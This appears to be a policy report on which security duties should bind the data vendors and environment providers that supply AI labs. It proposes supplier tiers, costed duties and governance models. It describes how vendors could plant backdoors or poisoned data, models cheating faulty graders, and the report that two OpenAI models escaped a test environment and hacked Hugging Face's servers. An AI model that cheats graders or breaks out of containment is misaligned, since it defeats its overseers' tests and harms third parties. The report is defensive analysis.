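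Suppose a federal agency buys a chatbot to answer questions about pensions. A year earlier, a data vendor wrote some of the rubrics used to train it. The clause doesn't apply to the vendor, because the vendor has never seen government data. If the lab later sends the vendor some of the agency's conversations for experts to rate the answers, the vendor becomes a subcontractor under the definition. Rating the answers would probably count as developing or monitoring the model, so the lab would have to pass the clause on to the vendor.

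The June draft was organised around roles instead. It required a contractor to oversee the companies that developed, operated, integrated or provided the language model, either by passing on the requirements or by getting attestations (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). A data vendor doesn't clearly fit any of those roles, so the final version may not have excluded many vendors that the draft would have covered.

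Bruce Andrews, an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for the change in a comment to GSA that Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That rule works well for keeping government data secret, because a company that never receives the data can't leak it. But it is poor protection against sabotage, because someone can plant a backdoor during training without seeing any government data, and the model can carry the backdoor into the agency.

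The clause does put some pressure on the lab to choose its suppliers well. Under the final text, the lab must:

- use its "best efforts" to vet the subcontractors that the clause covers, and keep records of having done so;
- report a serious violation of the clause within 72 hours;
- tell the agency within seven days about a significant change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe, less truthful or worse at its job.

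The last of these could apply to a bad delivery from any vendor, including one that has never handled government data. If a lab retrained the pension chatbot on faulty graders and it began giving more wrong answers, the lab would have to report the change, but it could do so only if it noticed. An agency can also run its own automated tests of the model's truthfulness and safety, and can suspend the model at any time. Ordinary tests might well catch wrong answers about pensions, but they probably wouldn't catch a backdoor.

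GSA capped the contractor's liability for the cost of decommissioning the model if the government ends an order because of the contractor's fault. The cap is 25 per cent of the order's value, or $2 million on an $8 million order. A lab that had to pay this because of a vendor's bad data could recover the money only if its contract with the vendor or the general law allowed it.

The clause also doesn't require its rules on foreign control to be passed down to the makers of a "fully open" model, who must publish its training and testing datasets as well as its weights and code. Publishing only the weights doesn't qualify. Publishing the datasets would let outsiders look for poisoned items, but a lab that has paid $2,000 a task for legal environments is unlikely to share them with its rivals.

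### A Senate bill about sabotage and access

Labs would face more direct questions about their training data under a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, so it would cover some leading labs but probably no environment startup. It was still a proposal in October 2026.

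These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and training. They would also have to report any unauthorised access to their data or models, and any theft or sabotage of them. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still correct. They would report national security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities within seven days.

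How far this reached into the supply chain would depend on the regulations, which the Pentagon would have 180 days to write. If "access to training" included outside task writers, a lab would have to ask its vendors who those writers were. If the phrase covered only people who can log in to the lab's training systems, most experts at data vendors would not appear on the list. The Pentagon would also have to decide whether a lab must report a theft of its rubrics from a vendor's server, as may have happened at Mercor.

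### What the EU asks for

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for general-purpose models apply to the lab, which must document where its training data came from and how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data. It must also publish a summary of the training content. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the lab must also protect it with adequate cybersecurity. A lab can hardly document the origin of a vendor's data without the vendor's help, so it has a reason to ask for provenance records, but the Act doesn't require the vendor to supply them.

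Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and any company that supplies tools, services, components or processes for it to sign a written agreement. This must set out the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the law. The Act's introductory text lists training, retraining and testing among the purposes of these supplies, so the article probably covers a vendor whose experts rate answers for a recruitment program. Article 15 also requires makers to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The high-risk rules don't cover the same vendor's ordinary work on a lab's general-purpose model, and the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay them.

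A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how labs can meet their duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Most of the chapter's security measures protect unreleased model weights from theft, for example through background checks on employees and contractors who could access them. An expert who writes rubrics at home has no access to the weights, so wouldn't need a check. Under the chapter, labs should also check training data for signs of tampering, which is relevant to data vendors, but each lab can choose its own method. Checks for tampering also wouldn't catch a grader that was wrong from the start.

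### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold no data vendor is likely to approach. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights and use outside assessors to judge catastrophic risks. A lab could therefore end up disclosing how it generally uses a tester such as Irregular, but the law doesn't require the tester to do anything.

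SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These are mainly incidents involving physical harm, loss of control over a model, or a model that deceives its developer in dangerous ways, so a theft of rubrics from Mercor wouldn't qualify. The law's whistleblower protections cover only certain employees of the developer who work on these risks. A contractor at a data vendor who noticed poisoned tasks would have to rely on other laws.

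As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but shortens the normal reporting time to 72 hours. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Workers' records

Privacy law makes a company directly responsible for protecting the identity documents and bank details it collects from experts for its own purposes, whoever its customers are. The GDPR's rules on processors cover only the personal data that a vendor handles on the lab's behalf. Every American state also has a law requiring companies to notify people after certain breaches of their personal information.

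California's privacy law has fully covered job applicants, employees and independent contractors since 2023. If a company's poor security lets someone steal certain unencrypted personal data, each affected Californian can claim roughly $100 to $800 without proving a financial loss. If all 40,000 people in the first lawsuit against Mercor were Californians with valid claims, the total would be $4 million to $32 million, or about 1 to 5 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of them surely live elsewhere, so the total under this law would be lower.

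These laws give a vendor a financial reason to protect its experts' passports, but they do very little to protect a lab's rubrics. The people who could sue over a stolen passport have no claim over a corrupted grader.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance called AI Data Security. It treats the data supply chain as one of three main sources of risk, along with maliciously modified data and data that gradually stops resembling the real world. The guidance recommends recording where data came from, using hashes to detect changes, and having trusted parties digitally sign each revision.

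Much of the supply-chain advice concerns large datasets gathered from the web. One risk with these datasets is that someone can buy an expired web address listed in one and replace the pictures stored there. A lab that orders tasks from a vendor has an advantage over one that downloads such a dataset, because it knows whom to ask about the data and can refuse to pay. The lab could attach the guidance to its contract as a schedule and require the vendor to sign every delivery.

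In August 2025, NIST proposed more detailed guidance in a series of control overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security measures to particular uses. One overlay is for AI developers. NIST can't require commercial labs or their vendors to follow it, but section 1513 directs the Pentagon to draw on NIST's publications, so a recommendation could eventually become a condition of a defense contract.

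### What the labs publish

Labs' public safety frameworks deal mainly with dangerous capabilities and the theft of model weights. However, the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how it would protect models that needed its stricter security standard, even in a partner's environment. That would be relevant to a vendor that hosted an unreleased model, but not to one that only delivered graders.

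Google publishes a code of conduct for its suppliers, and Meta uses one from the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group that began with electronics manufacturers. These codes focus on working conditions, safety, the environment and business ethics. They matter to human raters, but they are too general to guide a vendor in testing a grader. Microsoft's supplier requirements are far more specific about security.

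Some labs' terms of service for their models also bind data vendors as customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models. If an expert pastes Claude's answers into training examples for another lab, the expert or the vendor may be breaking Anthropic's terms, and the lab that bought the examples may be training on a rival model's output without knowing it. The restriction protects the labs' commercial interests, but it also gives vendors a reason to keep chatbot answers out of work that is supposed to come from people.

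OpenAI has been more specific about outside testers. The review it promised after the incidents in the summer of 2026 also covers how it identifies riskier tests, agrees on their scope and decides whether to lower a model's safeguards. In August, OpenAI also said that within weeks it would bring together national AI institutes, independent testers and other labs to work on shared practices, but it doesn't seem to have published the resulting rules. The August announcement lists subjects for OpenAI to consider, without instructions for testers when a model reaches the internet. It covers tests of models but not the environments that labs buy for training.

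### What remains in private contracts

Suppliers charge more for exclusive environments, so some contracts must restrict resale. If Kourabi and Patel are right about Anthropic's sandbox requirements, Anthropic also sets technical conditions.

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days of the breach, but outsiders can't tell whether its contract gave it that right or Mercor just didn't object. They also can't tell how soon Mercor had to warn its customers, whether those customers could inspect its systems, or whether Scale had to delete Google's instructions when Google left. Nor can they tell who would pay if a faulty batch of graders spoiled a training run that could cost far more than the graders did.

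The lawsuits against Mercor may make some of these terms public, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other. But the workers are suing over their own data, so they may never need the clauses on graders, and companies often ask courts to seal commercial contracts.

Labs may already have strict terms that they keep private, either to avoid helping saboteurs or to keep other vendors from learning what they conceded to Mercor. Without public terms, a fifteen-person startup can't find out what a lab will demand until it is negotiating a deal, and a hospital or government agency buying the finished model has to rely on the lab's own account of how it controls its suppliers.

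## Which obligations should cover data vendors and environment providers?

A startup that makes bug-fixing tasks from public code needs fewer rules than a firm that runs a lab's unreleased model inside a simulated company. Nobody appears to have published a full set of duties for suppliers of post-training data. Unless attributed to someone, the tiers, duties and cost estimates suggested here are inferred from the known incidents and from rules written for other suppliers.

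### Sorting suppliers by what they hold

The closest published framework covers outside evaluators, who test models for labs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers. The middle level shows them some of the model's internal workings, and the highest can include its weights and training data. The paper then rates each kind of access against risks such as model theft, tampering and stolen credentials. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published the paper, and Google supported the project.

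The ratings only partly suit data vendors. Access to training data gets a high rating for accidental exposure and for helping a rival reconstruct a model's abilities, which fits the Mercor breach. It gets only a medium rating for tampering, because that rating is based on an outsider using knowledge of the data to aim an attack. A data vendor writes the data, so medium is probably too low. The categories concern leaks, attacks and misuse, and barely cover a test that reaches a third party's website by accident.

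For suppliers of post-training data, four tiers seem more useful:

- Public-style tasks. The supplier works from public material and learns little about the lab's plans.
- Confidential methods. The supplier holds rubrics, instructions or other files that show what the lab wants its next model to do.
- Unreleased models. The supplier can query or host a model before its release.
- Control of a setting where models act. The supplier runs the environment, so it decides what the model's commands can reach.

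A supplier's tier should depend on the job, since Mercor could write ordinary coding tasks for one lab while holding another lab's rubrics. A supplier whose work falls into two tiers takes on the duties of both. If a startup packages a copy of a shopping website in a container and the lab runs it, the lab controls the environment it runs in and has to check the container's isolation itself.

A supplier of public-style tasks can corrupt a model even if it holds little sensitive information. A scheme that classified suppliers only by the sensitivity of the information they hold, as CMMC does, would impose almost no requirements on such a supplier.

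### Twelve possible duties

Nobody seems to have published prices for these duties in this industry, so the costs in the table are rough guesses. Those that depend on labour use the Pentagon's figure of $260 an hour for an assessor.

| Duty | Model in defense, banking or cloud | Incident it addresses | What it would have missed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice within 72 hours | Defense, with a similar rule in banking | Mercor's breach | The days before anyone noticed the intruder | Some legal work and a person on call |
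| Audits and live tests | Banking | Mercor's six-day intrusion | The poisoned LiteLLM release, available for under three hours | $52,000 for a 200-hour attack |
| Separation of customers' data | Cloud | Several labs' exposure through Mercor | An intruder with an administrator's login | Little for separate storage, a lot for separate staff |
| Worker identity and access limits | Defense and cloud | Outsiders reaching Claude Mythos Preview | A genuine worker who misuses permitted access | Ten minutes of video per worker, plus setting up logins |
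| Flow-down | All three | None directly | LiteLLM and Trivy, which had no contract to copy a clause into | A few hours of a lawyer's time |
| Notice of ownership changes | Defense | Meta's purchase of 49 per cent of Scale | Files Scale already held | Almost nothing, unless it delays a sale |
| Deletion and exit | Banking | Google's departure from Scale | Copies on workers' own laptops | An inventory, then a day or two at the end |
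| Signed deliveries with a record of each item's maker | Partial | Doubt over whether Mercor's intruder changed files | A grader that was wrong when its maker signed it | $10,000 for a week's programming |
| Adversarial tests of graders | None | No public incident, but many faults in published audits | A backdoor with an unknown trigger | Perhaps $5 a task, plus expert time |
| Isolation check before every run | None | Irregular's test | A connection that opens during the run | Seconds of computing |
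| Target-name check before every run | None | Irregular's test | The run that went to a different site with a similar name | Seconds of computing |
| Logs and stop conditions | Partial | Irregular's test and the AI Security Institute's | An attack on a stranger that looks like part of the exercise | Storage, and a person who can stop a run |

The duties with no precedent in the other three sectors are mostly inexpensive to meet. Those sectors lack them because a bank's supplier, for example, doesn't normally write the tests used to train the bank's staff or run software that might attack third parties.

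### Warnings, access and exit

A 72-hour deadline needs a sensible threshold for which incidents it covers. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, disclosed two incidents at the end of August (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed METR's public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and it treated both incidents as near misses.

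A rule limited to serious breaches might have covered neither incident, although a lab that shares secrets with an evaluator would want to know about both. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, suggests that AI developers report significant incidents within 72 hours and summarise intrusion attempts every quarter. The same requirements would suit suppliers.

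The notice should also cover whether an intruder could have changed anything. Irregular adds that companies should agree in advance how to share evidence such as transcripts of a model's actions. This is sensible because a supplier that waits until after an incident may find that the transcripts one lab needs contain another lab's secrets.

Customers can handle much of the access control themselves. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains how the breach reached three of Fireworks' customers in different ways. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licences there without setting off Uber's alerts. Notion found its AI chat transcripts in the exposed data. At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, a key issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of coding agents' records. Those records contained credentials that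 nobody had removed, and the theft led to a tampered version of a software extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.

Cursor's case is the most relevant to labs because leaked records led to corrupted software. David recommends limiting what each key can open and where it can be used from, sending suppliers as little data as possible, and practising cutting a supplier off quickly. To practise, a lab could revoke all of one vendor's logins and check whether any of the vendor's access still works.

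Separation matters more as large vendors take on new kinds of customers. The Information reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, and *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) says the company is taking its evaluation of AI agents to ordinary businesses. A vendor of that size can give each customer its own storage, keys and project team. A fifteen-person startup can provide separate storage and keys, but probably not separate teams. It could instead promise that nobody who works on one lab's confidential project will work on a rival's for six months afterward.

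Australia's cyber agency now tells company boards to treat foreign ownership and control of their AI providers as a cyber risk, according to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*. For a lab, it matters more whether the owner competes with it or supplies its rivals. Dina notes that Mercor's chief executive had personally invested in Deeptune before Mercor bought it. A duty to disclose only a sale of the company would not have required Deeptune to tell its customers about that investment, so the duty should also cover large investments.

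Identity checks have a similar gap, because they don't show who did the work. A researcher at a younger lab asked Barber and Denain, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" Nobody has a reliable answer, but a vendor can pay a second expert to solve a sample of tasks without seeing the first expert's solution. This at least catches tasks that no competent person could have written.

Flow-down clauses are useful for secrets that a vendor passes to a staffing platform, but they wouldn't clearly have prevented any of the five known incidents. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, official Australian guidance on supply chains, advises organisations to put security requirements in contracts and set out who is responsible for what. For a test like Irregular's, a line naming the person who confirms that the internet connection is off would have been more useful than most standard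 clauses.

### Signed deliveries and hostile tests

To sign a delivery, the supplier computes a hash of every file and signs the list with a private key, so the lab can detect any later change. Beside each hash, the supplier records who made the item, who reviewed it, and which model helped. After a break-in, the supplier could compare its graders with the signed list in minutes. The supplier can list workers by code number and keep their names itself, to avoid sending thousands of people's details to the lab.

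Banerjee, writing for a computing policy newsletter at the think tank IAPS, gives another reason to keep such records. If a lab knows that nobody has altered its training data, it can run the entire dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. A backdoor's trigger must be somewhere in the data that introduced it, so this could reveal both the trigger and the behaviour. He admits that this would take a lot of computing and that the lab may need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

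Some poisoned training data has no trigger to detect. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, none of which identified him on its own. The model adopted a broadly harmful Hitler persona. A reviewer reading the items one at a time could honestly have approved them all, and the supplier could have signed every one.

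He also points out that AI integrity, meaning protection from secret changes, has no equivalent of RAND's framework for protecting model weights from theft. A lab that wants signed deliveries will therefore have to write most of the standard itself.

Adversarial tests of graders are easier to specify. Before paying, the lab has a strong model try to earn the score without doing the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to this kind of cheating as the most important sign of quality. Suppliers commonly leave a program's later history in the repository, where the model can look up the real fix. One founder said closing such gaps takes "many many iterations".

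Testing a task's grader costs little compared with the spending it protects. Mechanize, an environment company, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on computing to train on each task, according to Barber and Denain. If a lab buys a task for $200, spends $2,400 training on it and spends $50 testing its grader, the test adds less than 2 per cent to the total.

A contract could limit how many tasks in a delivery a model can cheat on. For example, the lab draws 300 tasks at random from each delivery and gives an attacking model ten attempts at each. If the model cheats successfully on more than three tasks, the supplier repairs the batch at its own expense and the lab tests a new sample. The lab should change the attacking model from time to time, or suppliers will learn to stop only that model.

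Poisoning needs a different exercise. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise private security companies to try to poison leading models. On a smaller scale, a lab could ask a willing vendor to hide a harmless backdoor in one delivery. The lab would keep that delivery out of real training and see whether its own staff find the backdoor.

### Extra duties for anyone who runs the environment

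Before each run, a short program inside the environment should try to reach several outside addresses, and the run should not start if any of them replies. If the run needs some internet access, the customer and the provider should write down the permitted addresses, and the program should check that everything else is blocked.

Irregular's plan to recheck fictional names before each run would help, but a provider could avoid the problem more simply by using addresses that end in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own them. However, a capable model may infer from such an address that it is in a test, which spoils a realistic exercise. A provider that needs a realistic name can buy the domain, usually for less than $20 a year.

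Logs are harder to use well in hacking tests, where false alarms are common. Irregular also notes that security tools mainly protect an organisation from attackers, and few protect outsiders from a skilled attacker inside it. Halting the run at the first attempt to contact an address that isn't on the list avoids some of this difficulty, because the software doesn't have to judge whether a command is malicious.

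The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) gives similar advice for tests of models' hacking skills. It tells organisations to use short-lived credentials and practise emergency shutdowns. It also tells them not to rely on prompts or a model's own safeguards to contain the model; in Irregular's test, the false prompt made matters worse.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted most of these measures after its own incident. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. Old logs can also be useful after another organization's incident; METR searched its past evaluations in August and found no evidence so far that a model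 had attacked an outsider.

Matched to the four tiers, the duties would look like this:

| What the supplier holds | Duties |
|---|---|
| Public-style tasks | Incident notice, signed deliveries, grader tests, and flow-down of these to subcontractors |
| Confidential methods | The same, plus separation, worker checks, deletion, ownership notice and a right to audit |
| Unreleased models | Everything for confidential methods, plus short-lived logins limited to one model and a yearly live test |
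| Control of a setting where models act | Incident notice, isolation and name checks, logs and stop conditions, plus duties for anything else it holds |

### What would it cost a small startup?

Suppose an environment startup of fifteen people has one customer, a lab that pays it $400,000 a quarter, or $4.8 million over three years. That is the middle of the $300,000 to $500,000 quarterly range that a researcher described to Barber and Denain. A defense-style outside assessment would cost about $102,000, or 2 per cent of the three-year total. But the startup would have to pay early, and the assessment would take a quarter of its first payment (34 per cent if the lab paid $300,000 a quarter, 20 per cent if it paid $500,000). The Small Business Administration's estimate is much higher, at $593,800, which would use up the whole first payment and nearly half of the second.

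Suppose the startup has three labs of the same size as customers, and each insists on its own assessment. The startup might prepare only once, for about $71,000, but it would pay the assessors' $31,000 fee three times, for a total of $164,000. If the labs accept one shared assessment, the total falls to $102,000, or $34,000 per lab.

Sharing makes the assessment affordable, but the assessors still wouldn't try to cheat a grader or check whether a simulated network was isolated. With one customer and tasks priced at $1,000 each, the startup delivers 1,600 tasks a year. For almost the same money, someone could pay for:

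- a 200-hour live attack that tries to steal a rubric and alter a grader ($52,000);
- a program that signs deliveries and records who made each item ($10,000);
- a program that reports any grader change without an approval ($10,000);
- a model's attempts to cheat on all 1,600 tasks, at $5 each ($8,000);
- a day of an expert's time on each of ten graders ($20,800).

The total is $100,800. Most of this work has to be repeated every year, unlike the defense assessment, so it would cost about $262,000 over three years, or 5.5 per cent of the contract. If three labs shared the live attack and the two programs but each paid for tests of its own tasks, the cost would fall to about 3 per cent of the startup's revenue.

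The startup would still need basic security, such as two-factor authentication. A small firm on a rented cloud service can turn this on in about a day, and an assessor can confirm it in minutes.

### Who could impose the duties?

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records and payment cards. They concluded that a successful regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. Little data on the regimes' results is public, so they couldn't determine which one produces the best security.

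The cases show what happens when one of the four elements is weak. American health-privacy law covers more than a million organisations, but its regulator was at one point down to 60 investigators, or one for roughly every 17,000 organisations. When the regulator began checking a sample, it found widespread violations that self-assessments had missed. Electricity standards were voluntary for years, and some companies followed them poorly, until Congress made penalties possible in 2005. The chemical regime lost its legal force in 2023, when its authority expired.

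The RAND study describes four models for governing the security of AI developers. The models need some adjustment to apply to data vendors, because the study wasn't written about developers' suppliers.

In the first model, Congress passes a law and an office in the Commerce Department enforces it with inspections, government-run attacks and fines that start at $10 million for the worst violations. Mitch and colleagues expect this model to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden. They sort developers by how much computing they use to train models, which would leave out data vendors. But developers in the upper tiers would have to assess weaknesses in their supply chains, so the regulator could check on vendors indirectly by asking developers how they control them.

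In the second model, an AI branch of FedRAMP would authorise developers that want to sell to federal agencies. The required level of security would depend partly on how much harm could follow if someone altered the AI model during development. This addresses the danger from a bad delivery much more directly than CMMC does. It would apply only to labs that want government customers, though most of the leading American labs do.

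The third model is an industry consortium that writes standards, accredits auditors and publishes a register of certified companies. Membership is voluntary, but members agree to accept its rulings. Mitch and colleagues consider its incentives weak because the consortium has little power over a developer that refuses to join.

This model looks stronger for data vendors than for labs. A handful of labs buy most of what these vendors sell, and they could refuse to buy from an uncertified supplier, much as card companies can stop a shop from taking cards. The labs would need legal advice first, because competition authorities may object when rival buyers agree on terms for their suppliers. They would also have to keep to the agreement when only an uncertified supplier had enough of the experts they needed, such as cardiologists.

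The fourth model leaves security to the companies, while the government helps with standards, intelligence, hiring checks and simulated attacks. RAND rates it lowest for security, but it could still help small suppliers. US agencies already provide teams that run simulated attacks on defense contractors for free, and offering the same service to environment startups would remove the most expensive item in the example. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where labs and security agencies exchange warnings, which vendors could join.

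Recent developments favour voluntary arrangements. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) invited companies to develop practices that might later inform formal standards, and said the institute was not seeking to mandate anything. In September, leading labs promised outside evaluators access to training similar to what an employee has, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Those evaluators could ask to see how a lab checks its vendors' deliveries. Apollo warns that the promise may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence.

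The quickest route is probably for two or three labs to put the same short list of duties in their vendor contracts. They can already do this, and a startup could then prepare once for all of them. A law or purchasing rule would take longer but could cover labs that don't want to join.

### Would the rules do more harm than good?

Small firms have reason to worry about the cost. According to Mitch and colleagues, American startups with fewer than 50 employees have reported that the security rules for defense work keep them out of the market. The tiers would help because a supplier of public-style tasks would avoid the $52,000 live test. For suppliers that need the test, the lab could pay for it and choose the tester, which would also remove the supplier's temptation to hire a lenient one. The lab may then try to negotiate a lower price for the supplier's work, so the supplier could still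 pay some of the cost.

Delay is a serious problem for testers that have only 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. Most environment checks run in seconds, and the parties can settle access, stop conditions and contract terms weeks earlier. Grader tests take time because the supplier has to fix the faults they find. But a broken grader can waste a training run, and skipping containment checks can cause a longer delay than doing them, as happened with AISI's pause.

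Security specialists told Mitch and colleagues that rigid rules encourage companies to tick boxes without improving security. Small companies, however, struggle to write the risk assessments that flexible rules require. Requiring measured results avoids some of both problems. A supplier can't meet a limit of three exploitable tasks in 300 by writing a policy. But the measuring tool can be bad. Researchers who tested the scanners used to certify shops under the payment-card standard found that some missed known flaws, and the shops got their certificates anyway. Similarly, a weak attacking model would pass bad graders.

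Rules might also leave the market with fewer suppliers. A $52,000 test is about 3 per cent of annual revenue for a startup that brings in $1.6 million, but a negligible share for Mercor. Fewer suppliers would mean more accidents like Irregular's, in which one mistake affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) names all three labs as Irregular's customers. Shared assessments and free government tests would reduce the disadvantage for small firms without removing it. Labs could also reserve some of their orders for new suppliers, as governments often do for small businesses.

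Finally, labs could avoid supplier rules by doing the work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had already been "substantially more in-housing". This can help secrecy, because fewer companies hold the lab's plans, but it doesn't correct faulty graders or isolate tests. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Labs should therefore apply the grader and isolation duties to their own teams too, which would also reduce their incentive to move work in-house to escape the rules.
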